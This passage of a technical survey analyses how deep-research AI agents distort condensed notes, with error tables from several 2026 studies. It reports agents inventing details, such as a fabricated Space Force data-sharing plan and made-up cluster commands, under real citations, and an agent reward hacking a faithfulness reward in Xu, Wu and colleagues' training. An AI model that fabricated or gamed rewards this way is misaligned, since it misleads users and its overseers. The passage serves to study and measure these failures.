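4. If it has citations, the judge keeps only the passages whose sources the sentence also cites. If these don't support the sentence, the error is "insufficient citations".

The test treats the input as correct, so a researcher that faithfully repeats something the searcher made up will pass, and the error will count against the searcher. A simpler check tests whether the full page supports the snippets copied from it, since a copied passage can mislead without its context.

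Hirsch and colleagues compared the method with human judgement on 50 sentences from AI-Q. Two graduate students labelled each sentence independently, and a third settled disagreements. The method matched 76% of the final labels. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.62, compared with 0.71 between the two students. The method is therefore useful for finding weak steps, but any single verdict could be wrong. With only 50 sentences, the true rate of agreement could be from about 63% to 86%, and the comparison didn't cover the other two systems.

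### One page or several at once

The table shows error rates for 20 research tasks, with up to ten sentences or snippets per step in each task. Tavily is a commercial search service that returns snippets and its own written answer to each query.

| System | Step | Model or service | Number tested | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | Copied snippets | Tavily | 189 | 3.8% |
| AI-Q | Written answer from all results | Tavily | 192 | 62.0% |
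| AI-Q | Planner | GPT-5.2 | 121 | 22.0% |
| AI-Q | Researcher | Nemotron Nano 30B | 200 | 70.8% |
| AI-Q | Orchestrator | GPT-5.2 | 193 | 30.9% |
| MS-Agent | Copied snippets | GPT-5 nano | 110 | 6.4% |
| MS-Agent | Written summary of one page | GPT-5 nano | 110 | 0.9% |
| MS-Agent | Researcher | GPT-5 mini | 170 | 46.6% |
| MS-Agent | Reporter | GPT-5 mini | 190 | 61.6% |
| MS-Agent | Orchestrator | GPT-5 | 183 | 16.8% |
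| TrajectoryKit | Written summary of one page | gpt-oss-20b | 154 | 14.9% |
| TrajectoryKit | Researcher | gpt-oss-20b | 200 | 50.0% |
| TrajectoryKit | Orchestrator | gpt-oss-20b | 176 | 92.5% |

The mistake rates count citation errors as well as unsupported statements. Unsupported statements made up 79% of the AI-Q researcher's mistakes and about 56% of all its tested sentences. They made up 31% of the AI-Q orchestrator's mistakes and about 10% of its tested sentences. None of the MS-Agent orchestrator's mistakes were unsupported statements.

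Nearly all the mistakes in the searchers' written summaries are probably unsupported content. According to the appendix, every sentence in such a summary automatically cites the pages it condenses, so citation errors are unlikely. The 62.0% for Tavily's answers is therefore probably close to the share of sentences with unsupported content. But a sentence fails if any part of it lacks support, and some of Tavily's sentences are very long, so the share of unsupported claims may be lower.

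Condensing pages separately may be much safer, given the 62.0% for several pages and 0.9% or 14.9% for one page, but the number of pages is not the only difference between Tavily's answers and the other summaries. AI-Q requests the top three results and an answer to the query, while MS-Agent gives its model one page at a time with no query. We also don't know which model Tavily uses.

Comparisons within a single system are more informative. TrajectoryKit uses the same model throughout, and its error rate rises from 14.9% for summaries of one page to 50.0% for notes that draw on several sources. In MS-Agent, the researcher uses a stronger model than the searcher but makes far more errors, 92% of which are unsupported statements. Combining sources therefore seems hard even for a model that can condense one page well. But a researcher also has to draw conclusions and organise a longer text,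 so the number of sources may not be the only cause.

A stronger model may also make fewer mistakes. GPT-5 nano's single-page summaries in MS-Agent had one mistake in 110 sentences, while gpt-oss-20b's in TrajectoryKit had about 23 in 154. Hirsch and colleagues attribute the difference to the models, but TrajectoryKit's model could also receive four times as much text from a page, sometimes with an instruction about what to focus on.

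In AI-Q and MS-Agent, unsupported content makes up a smaller share of the mistakes at the orchestrator, even though information has passed through several steps by then. This may be because these systems give the orchestrator their strongest model. TrajectoryKit, which uses one small model throughout, shows no such decrease. Separating the effect of the model from that of the role would require running the same system with different models in each role.

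### Tracing an error back from the report

To find where errors in the final report began, Hirsch and colleagues picked out sentences that needed a citation but lacked support from the pages they cited. They checked each sentence against the orchestrator's input. If the orchestrator had made a mistake, they attributed the error to it and stopped. Otherwise, they moved to the step that had written the supporting passage and repeated the check there, continuing until they found an error or reached an original web page.

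| System | Report sentences supported by their citations | Where the errors began | Share of errors that were unsupported content |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | Orchestrator 84.7%, researcher 14.8%, searcher 0.4% | about 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | Orchestrator 52.6%, reporter 47.4% | about 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | Orchestrator 100% | 95% |

The percentage of supported sentences is a poor measure of faithfulness on its own. MS-Agent scores much lower than AI-Q on this measure partly because its reports sometimes cite the identifiers of internal notes, which are meaningless to a reader. If the traced errors are typical of all the failed sentences, about 8% of MS-Agent's report sentences that need a citation contain unsupported content, compared with 13% of AI-Q's and 88% of TrajectoryKit's. TrajectoryKit's orchestrator often attached an invented, precise statistic to a real source.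 The overall quality score was also a poor guide to faithfulness, because TrajectoryKit's reports scored about as well as MS-Agent's.

AI-Q's searcher makes mistakes in 62.0% of the sentences it writes, but only 0.4% of the errors in the final reports (one of about 236) were traced to it.

This is partly because the trace works backwards from the report and stops at the first faulty step, so a mistake by the orchestrator or researcher hides any earlier mistake by the searcher. As a simplified example, suppose every report sentence depends on one researcher sentence, which depends on one searcher sentence, and each step makes mistakes independently at the rates above. Out of 100 report sentences, the trace would attribute errors in 31 to the orchestrator and 49 to the researcher. It would reach the searcher for only the remaining 20 and attribute errors in 12 or 13 of them to it, about 14%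 of all the errors.

The actual share is much smaller, so something else must also keep the searcher's mistakes out of the reports. Many notes never get used, and the researcher can draw on Tavily's copied snippets instead of its written answers. The searcher's low share of the errors therefore doesn't show that the written answers are reliable. A step's share also changes when another step improves. Hirsch and colleagues tested two small repairs separately. After one of them, which told the orchestrator not to use uncited information, the researcher's share of the remaining errors rose from 14.8% to 23.0%.

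### How an invented detail reaches the reader

One of the traced errors began with Tavily's answer about a new US Space Force office for coordinating activity between the Earth and the Moon. The answer included a commitment to share tracking data with NASA, allied countries and civilian users through joint databases, which none of the retrieved pages mentioned. The researcher restated the commitment and attached the pages' addresses, and the orchestrator shortened it to "plans to integrate tracking data into shared SSA databases" (SSA stands for space situational awareness). The researcher and orchestrator were both faithful to their input, so the reader sees an invented plan with links to real articles.

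Shortening can also make a fabrication harder to recognise. In another run, AI-Q's researcher made up a procedure for resizing a Google computing cluster on a schedule, including commands that don't appear in the documentation it cited. An engineer who tried those commands would soon discover the mistake, but the orchestrator left them out of the report. It reduced the procedure to a vague recommendation and kept the citation.

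In a third example, the error was a lost source, not an invented fact. A researcher had figures for how much pension funds invest in infrastructure but cited an OECD report that didn't support them. The orchestrator copied both the figures and the citation. Nothing in its input indicated a problem, and the mismatch could be found only by comparing with the researcher's own input.

Agents can recover more easily from errors they can see. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examined the tool calls, searches and page requests of MiroThinker-30B, a model for search agents. On GAIA, 3,145 of its 4,362 steps had a fault, such as using the wrong tool for a task, but it still answered 63% of the questions correctly. When a request fails, the agent usually gets an error or an empty result and can try something else, but it gets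 no such signal when a note contains a false sentence.

In a separate test, Yu and colleagues used GPT-5 to check for unsupported content in 100 runs each of two systems that write research reports. It found some in 25 runs of Open Deep Research, which used GPT-5, and in 80 runs of Step Deep Research, which used Step-3.5-Flash. These are counts of runs, so they can't be compared with Hirsch and colleagues' rates, which are based on sentences. GPT-5 was also judging its own output in Open Deep Research, and the two systems differ in design as well as model.

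### What commercial systems reveal

A complete trace requires a log of every step, which commercial systems don't usually provide. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, worked from the plans, searches and intermediate summaries that such systems display on their web pages. Their benchmark, DeepHalluBench, covers five commercial systems and an open-source one from Salesforce. It counts four kinds of error:

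- **Grounding:** the sources don't support a claim (fabrication), or the claim cites the wrong source (misattribution).
- **Noise-induced:** the system finds relevant evidence but doesn't use it.
- **Intent:** the system plans an action that departs from the user's request, or ignores one of the user's restrictions.
- **Propagation:** the system plans an action on the basis of an earlier unsupported claim.

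The check for grounding errors has two rounds. In the first, a checker compares each claim in the report with the documents it cites, and each intermediate claim with everything retrieved so far. A small entailment model settles the clear cases, and DeepSeek-V3.2 judges the rest.

The second round rechecks the claims that failed. A claim in the report counts as misattribution if a document it didn't cite supports it, and as fabrication if no retrieved document does. An intermediate claim can still pass if it is a reasonable inference from earlier supported claims or is common knowledge. This avoids penalising a system for ordinary reasoning, but it also lets a fact from the model's memory pass as common knowledge.

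The measure for unused evidence groups similar passages into clusters and ranks the clusters by relevance to the request. Each ignored cluster gets a penalty:

penalty = passages in the cluster × lower-ranked clusters used ÷ rank of the cluster

For example, if a system ignores the second-ranked cluster, which has three passages, but uses four less relevant clusters, the penalty is 3 × 4 ÷ 2 = 6. The final score is the total penalty divided by an estimate of the worst possible total, so it runs from 0 to 1, but it isn't the percentage of evidence ignored.

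Zhan and colleagues chose their 100 tasks to provoke errors, so the following results don't show how often errors occur in ordinary use. They ran two open-source systems on 322 candidate tasks and kept the 75 with the highest error scores. They also added 25 questions they had made unanswerable by changing a detail. All columns are percentages except the score for unused evidence.

| System | Fabrication | Misattribution | Unused evidence | Actions off request | Restrictions ignored | Propagation |
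|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0 | 11.0 | 0.28 | 0.4 | 18.8 | 1.1 |
| OpenAI | 14.6 | 7.5 | 0.31 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 0.6 |
| Perplexity | 9.8 | 12.2 | 0.39 | 3.1 | 18.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen | 11.5 | 11.4 | 0.24 | 1.9 | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| Grok | 15.1 | 12.6 | 0.48 | – | – | – |
| Salesforce | 10.6 | 21.4 | 0.10 | 2.2 | 28.5 | 0.9 |

Grok has no scores in the last three columns because it doesn't display its plans. In Gemini, OpenAI, Perplexity and Qwen, fabrication and misattribution together affect 22% to 23% of claims, even on tasks chosen for their difficulty. The AI-Q researcher's rate of unsupported sentences was more than twice that. But the two studies split text differently and used different rules, so the figures don't show that commercial systems are more faithful.

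The claim checker agreed with the labels in two standard fact-checking datasets 95.2% and 87.3% of the time. For the parts of the method that such datasets don't cover, two annotators reviewed 20 full runs, found problems in 71% of the items and revised the instructions. After two more rounds, 4% of the items still had problems. The annotators appear to have used the same 20 runs throughout, so the method may do worse on new ones.

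### Do early errors cause later ones?

Propagation affected 0.2% to 1.8% of planned actions. This measure leaves out unsupported claims that the system only repeats in later summaries or the report, so the low rate doesn't show that such claims rarely spread. In the Space Force example, the invented commitment reached the report but may not have changed any search.

Zhan and colleagues also linked errors into chains, mainly by testing whether one unsupported claim entailed a later one. In Gemini's and OpenAI's runs, more than 57% of the errors that began a chain occurred in the first third of the run. The researchers call this a domino effect and recommend correcting errors early.

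Chance alone could produce a similar figure. The first error in a chain comes before the others by definition, so it is likely to be early. If two linked errors fell at random points in a run, the chance that the earlier one was in the first third would be 1 − (2/3)² = 5/9, or about 56%. Entailment also doesn't establish that the first error caused the second, since a model could draw the same false claim from memory twice. Correcting errors early may still be worthwhile, because an early error can affect more later steps, but these figures don't show that early steps are especially prone to starting chains.

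Zhan and colleagues also report an "anchor effect", in which the systems used far fewer of the passages they retrieved late in a run, even when the later pages were more relevant. A system that relies on its first findings could miss a correction it has already retrieved. But the systems may also use less of the later pages because those pages repeat earlier ones. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in the Salesforce system, the pattern remained about as strong on 20 tasks.

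They also found that among the most relevant evidence, the systems ignored 83.6% of small clusters and 74.4% of large ones. They interpret this as a preference for repeated information, which would put minority findings at risk, but the gap doesn't establish such a preference. A cluster counts as used if the system uses any passage in it, so a larger cluster has more chances to count. If systems used 16.4% of passages at random, they would use 16.4% of single-passage clusters and about 30% of two-passage clusters, which is a larger gap than the one observed.

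### When a note keeps a wrong conclusion

Whether a later step can correct a wrong value in a note depends partly on what else the note contains. *Reclaim Evaluation* (Kwon, 2026) tested this with small problems. In one, someone buys 7 notebooks at $4 each and 9 pens at $2 each, but a planted remark puts the total cost of the pens at $27, so the model calculates an overall total of $55 instead of $46. A short memory of the conversation then goes into a new session, where the user tells the model that the cost of the pens is wrong and asks for the overall total again.

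If the memory contains only the total of $55, the model can't calculate the right answer, so the safe response is to decline. Grok 4.3 and Llama 3.1 8B always declined when the memory was empty, but when it contained the wrong total, Grok repeated it in 57% of trials and Llama gave a wrong total in 17%. Of the eight models Kwon tested, four from OpenAI and Anthropic declined in both cases. But when the output format required a number, they gave the wrong total from memory 72% to 100% of the time.

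These memories were written to keep the wrong conclusion and drop the prices. Kwon also had a model write the memory, which is closer to a condensing step. Llama 3.1 8B summarised conversations of about 25 turns in which the right answer depended on an easily overlooked rule, such as a rate or an exemption. GPT-4o-mini then tried to correct the answer using the summary. As the length limit tightened, its success rate fell from 46% to 0%, because the summaries lost the rule but kept the wrong conclusion and prominent, irrelevant details. GPT-4o-mini repeated the wrong value in up to 39% of trials, whereas with an empty memory it always declined. When Llama was told to keep whatever was needed to recalculate the answer, the success rate was 56% to 82%.

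The paper's subtitle, *A Lossy Memory Is Worse Than an Empty One*, is too general, because Kwon's tests use memories with a wrong conclusion, and a short note with the right one can help. The wrong memory did no extra harm to half the models unless the format forced an answer. On τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, some weaker models chose a wrong action even with an empty memory. The tests also used carried memory instead of search notes, and a search agent can often retrieve the source again. The closest match to these tests in a research system is a method like ReSum, in which the agent restarts from a summary of its own history.

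Keeping the source figures doesn't help if some are missing and the model isn't told. When a length limit cut off part of a list of purchases, Claude Opus 4.8 added up the rest and presented the result as the full total in all 96 trials. After Kwon added a line saying how many of the original items remained, Claude pointed out the gap or declined to answer in 94 of 96. Llama 3.1 8B did so in only 6 of 96, so the warning doesn't work for every model.

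Kwon also measured how far one error spreads when each step depends on the last. The model kept a running total over eight purchases, and Kwon planted a wrong subtotal at the first. Only a memory of up to 200 characters carried over between steps. When the memory kept the conclusion but dropped the prices, Llama got an average of 7.3 of the eight totals wrong and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 7.0 wrong. Neither made any mistakes without the planted error. When the memory kept the prices, a later correction could work in shorter chains, but by eight purchases the list no longer fit in the memory and no correction succeeded.

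This is close to a worst case, since every total includes the previous one. Many searches in a research system are independent, which may be one reason DeepHalluBench found so few planned actions based on earlier errors. An error is likely to travel furthest when later steps calculate or search with a value from a note without going back to its source.

### Can a model find the faulty step?

Checking every step takes time, so a developer might prefer to give a language model the whole run and ask where the agent went wrong. In *AgentHallu*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 693 runs by seven agent systems. The runs averaged 7.6 steps, and in 443 of them the agent gave a plausible but wrong answer. The models had to find the earliest step whose correction would have led to the right answer.

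The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found the right step in 41.1% of the faulty runs, and GPT-5 found it in 32.7%, compared with 8.7% for random guessing. For retrieval errors, Gemini found the right step 45.1% of the time. More than half of these errors (46 of 82) were summaries that misrepresented what the agent had retrieved, so they closely resemble errors in condensed notes.

GPT-5's accuracy fell from 40.3% for runs of up to five steps to 23.9% for runs of 11 or more. Giving it the run one step at a time, and having it decide after each step whether an error had occurred, raised its overall accuracy to 42.7% but used more than three times as many tokens.

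The scores probably understate how well these models would do on ordinary runs, because Liu and colleagues removed every run on which four of the tested models agreed. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The task is hard for people too. Even with a worked solution, the human annotators initially agreed on the faulty step only 77.9% of the time.

Errors are hard to locate partly because it is unclear which step should count as faulty. Suppose a searcher invents a figure and the orchestrator then adds an invented cause for it. Hirsch and colleagues' trace would place the fault with the orchestrator, because that error is the first one found when working backward from the report. Liu and colleagues would place it with the searcher if correcting the figure would have led to the right answer. Checking each note against its own input would find both errors,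 and a developer would need to fix both.

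## Do correct final answers show that the condensed text was faithful?

As Man and colleagues point out, a model can answer correctly from an unfaithful note, so its accuracy can be high even when many of its notes are bad. Most papers on condensing still check only the final answer, which is faster. Question sets such as HotpotQA come with reference answers, so software can score thousands of answers automatically, whereas judging a note means reading the documents behind it. Users also care more directly about the answer than about an intermediate note.

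### How answers and notes come apart

A model may be able to answer a question correctly without the condensed text. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, a model trained to reason without a search tool answered 53.9% of TriviaQA questions correctly, while RECON's larger agent, which searches and reads notes, answered 67.5% correctly. Many of RECON's correct answers may therefore not have depended on its notes.

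A later search can also recover information that a note left out. If a note omits the year a dam opened, the model will probably notice and search again, and the final answer will be correct even though the first note was incomplete. This works only for gaps the model can recognise. If the original report set a limit on the water level and the note reads only "The dam is safe", nothing in the note suggests that a limit is missing.

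Some questions need only one of the facts in a note. The note about the invented trial from earlier left out a condition and added a European approval, but a model asked how many adults took part would still correctly answer 212.

The opposite mismatch occurs when the document is wrong, as with the old census figure. The note is then faithful, but the answer counts as an error.

Researchers have seen several of these patterns in real runs. *SearchAtlas* (2026) includes an audit of 100 searches whose answers didn't match their scores for how well organised the search was. Some correct answers came from prior knowledge instead of retrieved evidence, and some well-organised searches ended in a wrong answer.

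In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) had people label 2,044 steps in 437 chains of reasoning about supplied text. Of the chains with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the correct answer. The rate in ordinary use could be quite different, because the researchers chose chains on which automatic judges had disagreed.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a system answers 100 questions, each from one condensed note.

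| | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful note | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Unfaithful note | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Accuracy is 80%, but 30 notes are unfaithful, and 20 of those led to correct answers. A developer who reviewed only the notes behind the wrong answers would find just 10 of the 30 unfaithful notes.

A correct answer is weak evidence that a note is faithful. If we don't know whether the answer is correct, the chance that the note is faithful is 70%. A correct answer raises that chance to 60/80, or 75%, and a wrong answer lowers it to 50%.

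A change that improves accuracy can make the notes less faithful. Suppose a new prompt encourages the model to fill gaps from memory. In 8 of the 10 cases with a faithful note and a wrong answer, the note now includes the right answer, although the page doesn't. Accuracy rises from 80% to 88%, and the number of unfaithful notes rises from 30 to 38. The date FaviComp added for *Skeptic* was an addition of this kind.

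### RECON: better answers and a small check of the notes

RECON adds a condensing model to Search-R1, an agent trained by reinforcement learning to search. The condensing model first learns to pick out relevant passages and then to imitate GPT-4o-mini's summaries. It then stays frozen while reinforcement learning trains the agent to give answers that exactly match the reference. Xu and colleagues froze it because training both models together makes learning unstable.

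The accuracy figures below are averages over seven question sets. The other figures are for the agent with 7 billion parameters.

| Measure | Search-R1 | RECON |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match, 3-billion-parameter agent | 30.3% | 34.7% |
| Exact match, 7-billion-parameter agent | 43.1% | 44.4% |
| Context length in tokens | 948 | 620 |
| Seconds per question | 28.8 | 19.9 |
| Searches per question | 2.13 | 1.84 |

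The context is 35% shorter. Xu and colleagues report relative accuracy gains of 14.5% and 3.0%, which equal 4.4 and 1.3 percentage points. Nearly half of the smaller agent's average gain comes from Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions. Both agents did slightly worse than Search-R1 on PopQA.

The comparison also gives RECON a larger budget. Its agent receives five passages per search and can search up to five times, while Search-R1 is limited to three passages and three searches. Xu and colleagues respond that the larger budget isn't enough by itself. When they skipped the first training stage but kept the budget, the smaller agent scored 29.5%, and the larger agent's training collapsed. This shows that a poor condensing model can waste the extra passages, but not how well Search-R1 would do with five uncondensed passages and five searches.

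Xu and colleagues acknowledge that exact match doesn't measure faithfulness or lost evidence, so one of them read 100 summaries written for Natural Questions. Of these, 86 kept the information needed to answer the question. The other 14 lost some of it, such as a name, a date, a number or part of a phrase. Xu and colleagues note that the agent often makes up for such losses by searching again, but they don't report how often.

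This check counted only missing information, so a summary with the right answer and an invented detail would pass. Some of the 14 losses may also be failures of the search, since in two of the three examples the paper prints, the quoted documents don't contain the answer. In one, the question is what "HP" means in the game *War and Order*, but the quoted documents are about Hewlett-Packard. According to the summary, the documents don't explain the term, which seems to be a faithful account.

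RECON also has a "factual correctness" setting, whose prompt allows only statements that the documents directly support. GPT-4o-mini's summaries for this setting were 2% longer than those for the "clarity" setting used in the experiments. Comparing the two settings would show whether the stricter summaries lower answer accuracy, but Xu and colleagues don't report that comparison.

### The same text with different readers

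Accuracy also depends on which model reads the condensed text. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) tested this in *Compression Is Not Evaluation-Neutral* by storing one compressed version of the documents for each question and giving the same text to every model that answered the question. They call these models readers.

Twenty readers answered 500 HotpotQA questions from both the full paragraphs and the output of extractive RECOMP. The weakest reader gained 23.8 percentage points from compression, while the strongest lost 0.2. Both received the same compressed text, so its faithfulness and completeness were the same for each. A paper that tested only one of these two readers would report either a large benefit from this compressor or none, depending on which it chose.

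Compression also made the readers look more alike. The gap between the weakest and the strongest shrank from 31.8 points to 7.8, so only 24.5% of it remained. A developer who replaced the first model with the second, but kept the same compressor, would see a quarter of the improvement. The estimate is rough, with an interval from about 0% to 38%. Results for other compressors on HotpotQA varied widely:

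| Compressor | Readers | Average change in accuracy | Share of the gap that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXIT | 20 | +1.7 points | 83.6% |
| RECOMP, extractive | 20 | +7.4 points | 24.5% |
| One shared summary | 9 | +13.6 points | 18.1% |
| RECOMP, abstractive | 11 | −0.2 points | 13.8% |

The shared summary improved accuracy the most but removed most of the difference between readers. EXIT barely changed average accuracy and kept most of the difference. Across all tests scored by exact match, which covered four question sets, 13.4% to 83.6% of the difference remained.

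An average gain can also hide many new errors. With extractive RECOMP, 19.1% of all answers changed from wrong to right, while 35.7% of the answers that had been right became wrong. Together with the average gain of 7.4 points, these figures imply that about 33% of answers were right with the full paragraphs. Out of every 100 answers, compression therefore corrected about 19 and spoiled about 12.

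Smaller gaps are harder to detect. Panthi and Abdelfattah used half of the HotpotQA questions to find pairs of readers that differed by a statistically significant amount on the full paragraphs. Only 41.7% of those pairs still differed significantly in the same direction on the compressed text.

Compression narrowed the gap between readers much more than changing the search method did. In a test with 12 readers on LongMemEval, a benchmark of long conversations, a different search method replaced 45.9% of the retrieved passages but kept 92.3% of the gap. A compressor called SIEVE kept 53.8% of the gap between the same readers. The experiments don't establish why compression has this effect. It may remove text that mainly distracts weaker models, along with evidence that stronger models would have used.

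### What training on correct answers rewards

If accuracy is an unreliable test of notes, it may also be an unreliable training target. *Less Is More* (2025) presents a compressor trained entirely on whether another model answers correctly from its summary. The reward combines exact match with word overlap and doesn't compare the summary with the documents. A summary that leads to the right answer therefore gets the full reward even if it includes an invented statement or leaves out a condition that the question doesn't require.

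AutoRefine's training looks at the condensed text as well as the answer, but in a limited way. Shi and colleagues calculate the reward as follows:

1. The answer score is the F1 overlap between the words in the model's answer and those in the reference answer: 2 × shared words ÷ (words in the model's answer + words in the reference answer).
2. If this score is above zero, it becomes the whole reward.
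3. If it is zero, the software joins all the "refine" passages and looks for the words of the reference answer. If they are all there, the reward is 0.1. Otherwise it is zero.

The refine passages therefore affect the reward only when the answer is completely wrong, and the software never compares them with the retrieved documents. Suppose the question is when a dam opened, the right answer is 1958, and none of the retrieved pages gives the year.

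| Refine passage | Final answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| The pages do not give the year. | Unknown | 0 |
| The dam opened in 1932 or 1958. | 1932 | 0.1 |
| The dam opened in 1958. | 1958 | 1 |

Only the first passage is faithful, and it gets no reward. The reward can still encourage careful reading, because the documents are often the easiest place to find the answer. It also seems to improve accuracy. The full 3-billion-parameter version of AutoRefine averaged 40.5%, compared with 37.6% without the reward for refine passages and 31.2% without the passages or their reward.

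Shi and colleagues also tested whether the refine passages preserve important evidence, again by checking for the reference answer. During training, the share of passages containing it rose to about the same level as the share of searches that retrieved it. They conclude that the model learned to keep crucial evidence, but similar shares don't establish this. Some passages could have lost an answer that the documents contained, while others supplied one from the model's memory. Counting the refine passages that contain the answer when the documents don't would separate these two cases.

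There is some evidence that training on answers alone can make reasoning less faithful. Pham and colleagues found this in two of the three model sizes they trained. Adding a reward for faithful steps reversed the decline, much as FaithRL did for small models.

### Rewarding the use of evidence

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, measured three kinds of faithfulness in search agents.

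| Kind | Requirement | Scoring method |
|---|---|---|
| Think–search | The search query follows from the reasoning before it | An entailment model, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a judge |
| Information–think | The reasoning after a search makes valid use of the results | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a judge |
| Think–answer | The last passage of reasoning supports the final answer | An entailment model, and a check for the answer's words in that passage |

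The agents in the study don't write separate notes, so the closest equivalent to the faithfulness of notes is information–think faithfulness, which concerns what the model writes after reading the search results.

These are the results on HotpotQA, in percentages, with Claude's scores for the first two kinds and the word check for the third.

| Agent | Exact match | Information–think | Think–search | Think–answer |
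|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 7B | 43.3 | 56.4 | 81.7 | 77.4 |
| Search-R1 7B with format reward | 43.6 | 23.6 | 82.7 | 12.2 |
| ReSearch 7B | 40.6 | 58.6 | 80.8 | 91.2 |
| DeSA 7B | 42.4 | 16.0 | 25.6 | 48.5 |

The two versions of Search-R1 answered almost equally well, but the one trained with an extra reward for following the required format scored less than half as high as the other for its use of search results. Xu, Wu and colleagues read its output and found that it often went straight from one search to the next without discussing the documents.

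*RFEval* (2026) reports a similar result for a related quality, whether a model's stated reasoning determines its answer. After controlling for the model and the task, the researchers found no significant link between that quality and accuracy.

However, the information–think score measures faithfulness only loosely. Xu, Wu and colleagues define it as valid use of the evidence, but they ask the judge only whether the reasoning "considers" the retrieved information. The judge could therefore pass reasoning that discusses a page and then adds an invented detail, and would fail reasoning that ignores the page even if it contained no false statement.

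In one of their examples, the model clearly failed to use the evidence. It was asked what title Louisa Goldman's husband held. A retrieved page named Samuel Sachs and Louisa Goldman as the parents of the banker Walter Sachs, but the model concluded that there was no information about her husband. It eventually answered "partner", which was Walter's position at Goldman Sachs.

Xu, Wu and colleagues then added rewards for faithfulness to Search-R1's training. A correct answer earned 1 point, good use of search results 0.05, and an answer supported by the reasoning 0.02. They left out think–search faithfulness because it was already high. Claude was too slow and expensive to use during training, so they trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate its judgements of information–think faithfulness. On 100 examples, the Qwen model's judgements matched one researcher's 91% of the time.

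The table gives averages over seven question sets, again as percentages.

| Training reward | Exact match | Information–think | Think–answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 43.1 | 60.8 | 80.8 |
| Plus use of search results | 44.7 | 69.7 | 86.9 |
| Plus support for the answer | 43.9 | 65.2 | 86.5 |
| Plus both | 44.5 | 69.3 | 87.0 |

Rewarding the use of search results raised both faithfulness scores, and accuracy rose slightly. Three repeat runs averaged between 44.2% and 44.6% accuracy, so the small gain appears stable. The gain in information–think faithfulness is less certain because the Qwen judge scored the agents both during and after training. An agent could have learned to write text that this judge scores highly.

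In these results, Xu, Wu and colleagues introduced the extra reward gradually, after the first pass through the training questions. When they applied it from the start, information–think faithfulness reached 76.6%, but accuracy was only 43.3%. They call this reward hacking, meaning that the agent learned to earn the reward without doing the task better. It could also be a real trade-off, in which the agent used the documents more carefully but explored fewer ways of finding the answer. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these explanations, and it barely differs between this agent and the original one.

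### What accuracy measures well

Accuracy measures whether a note was useful, which faithfulness alone can't do, because a perfectly faithful note on an irrelevant page can contribute nothing to the answer. Accuracy also reflects the whole system, including whether the agent searched for the right thing and understood what it found. When Xu and colleagues left out the first stage of RECON's training, accuracy fell, which exposed a serious problem before anyone had to read the notes.

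A drop in accuracy can also show that evidence was lost. In the pilot study by Man and colleagues, accuracy was more than 80 percentage points lower with incomplete notes than with complete ones. The test is more informative when the questions require every piece of evidence and the model can't answer them from memory or search again. Even then, an invented detail, such as the European approval in the trial note, goes unnoticed if no question depends on it.

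## How can each statement be checked against the documents?

To find an invented detail that doesn't affect the answer, someone has to compare the note with its source documents, claim by claim. A full check involves saving the text, splitting the note into claims, replacing pronouns with what they refer to, finding the relevant passages, judging whether they support each claim, and totaling the results. A mistake in an early step can lead even a good checker to the wrong verdict.

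### Saving the exact text

Anyone checking a statement needs the text that the condensing model received, because web pages change and page-reading tools truncate long ones. If someone fetches a page again a week later, a faithful statement may look invented, or a newly added paragraph may seem to support a statement that the model made up. The log should therefore include the pages after any cleaning and truncation, the query, the earlier reasoning, the prompt, the note and the model's version.

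Kovács, He and colleagues (2026) met a similar problem in *Beyond Document Grounding* when they built test data for answers about computer code. A correct answer often uses a function defined outside the excerpt, and without that definition a checker can't tell whether the function is real or invented. The researchers therefore added the missing definitions to the evidence. For a condensed note, the checker should get exactly the same pages as the condensing model. The earlier reasoning should go in a separate field, so that the checker doesn't count a guess in it as evidence for the same claim in the note.

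### Splitting the note into claims

A checker that judges a whole note at once tends to miss a wrong detail among several correct ones. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) tested their company's commercial checker on news articles paired with summaries of several sentences. The system, which checks each part of a summary separately, caught 33 of 57 unsupported summaries. One of its component models, reading each summary whole, caught 21. The full system was right on 15 items that this component got wrong. AI agents that reviewed the errors attributed eight of those differences to reading one sentence at a time.

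Splitting a sentence into smaller parts is riskier, because it can separate a fact from its conditions. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) illustrates this with a sentence that gives France's population as 64.5 million in 2026, excluding overseas departments. The table shows how three methods divide the sentence and the score each would give if only the year were wrong.

| Method | Result of splitting | Score with a wrong year |
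|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | Three separate claims: the population, the year and the exclusion | 2/3 |
| VeriScore | One claim with both conditions | 0/1 |
| TriQua | One claim with two labelled conditions, judged together but counted separately | 2/3 |

RefChecker's first claim is only that France has 64.5 million people, so a page that counts the overseas departments would appear to refute it, even though the original sentence is correct. VeriScore avoids this problem but gives no credit for the correct population. TriQua keeps each claim's conditions attached during the check and has the model mark which part is wrong. On 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, TriQua's scores differed from human scores by about 0.08 on average, versus about 0.09 for VeriScore, so the practical gain is small.

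It can be better not to split short claims. When Liu and colleagues supplied the evidence for each claim, direct checking had an F1 score of 86.2 with one model and 87.6 with another, while TriQua scored 85.9 and 83.5. If a method rejects a claim whenever one part fails, each extra part adds another chance of rejecting it by mistake. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a family of small checkers, reports that splitting sentences changed GPT-4's accuracy by only 0.3 points while multiplying time and cost by two to four.

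A sensible compromise for a condensed note is to check each sentence together with its conditions, and split it only if it makes several assertions or fails the check. Splitting a sentence that fails helps locate the error.

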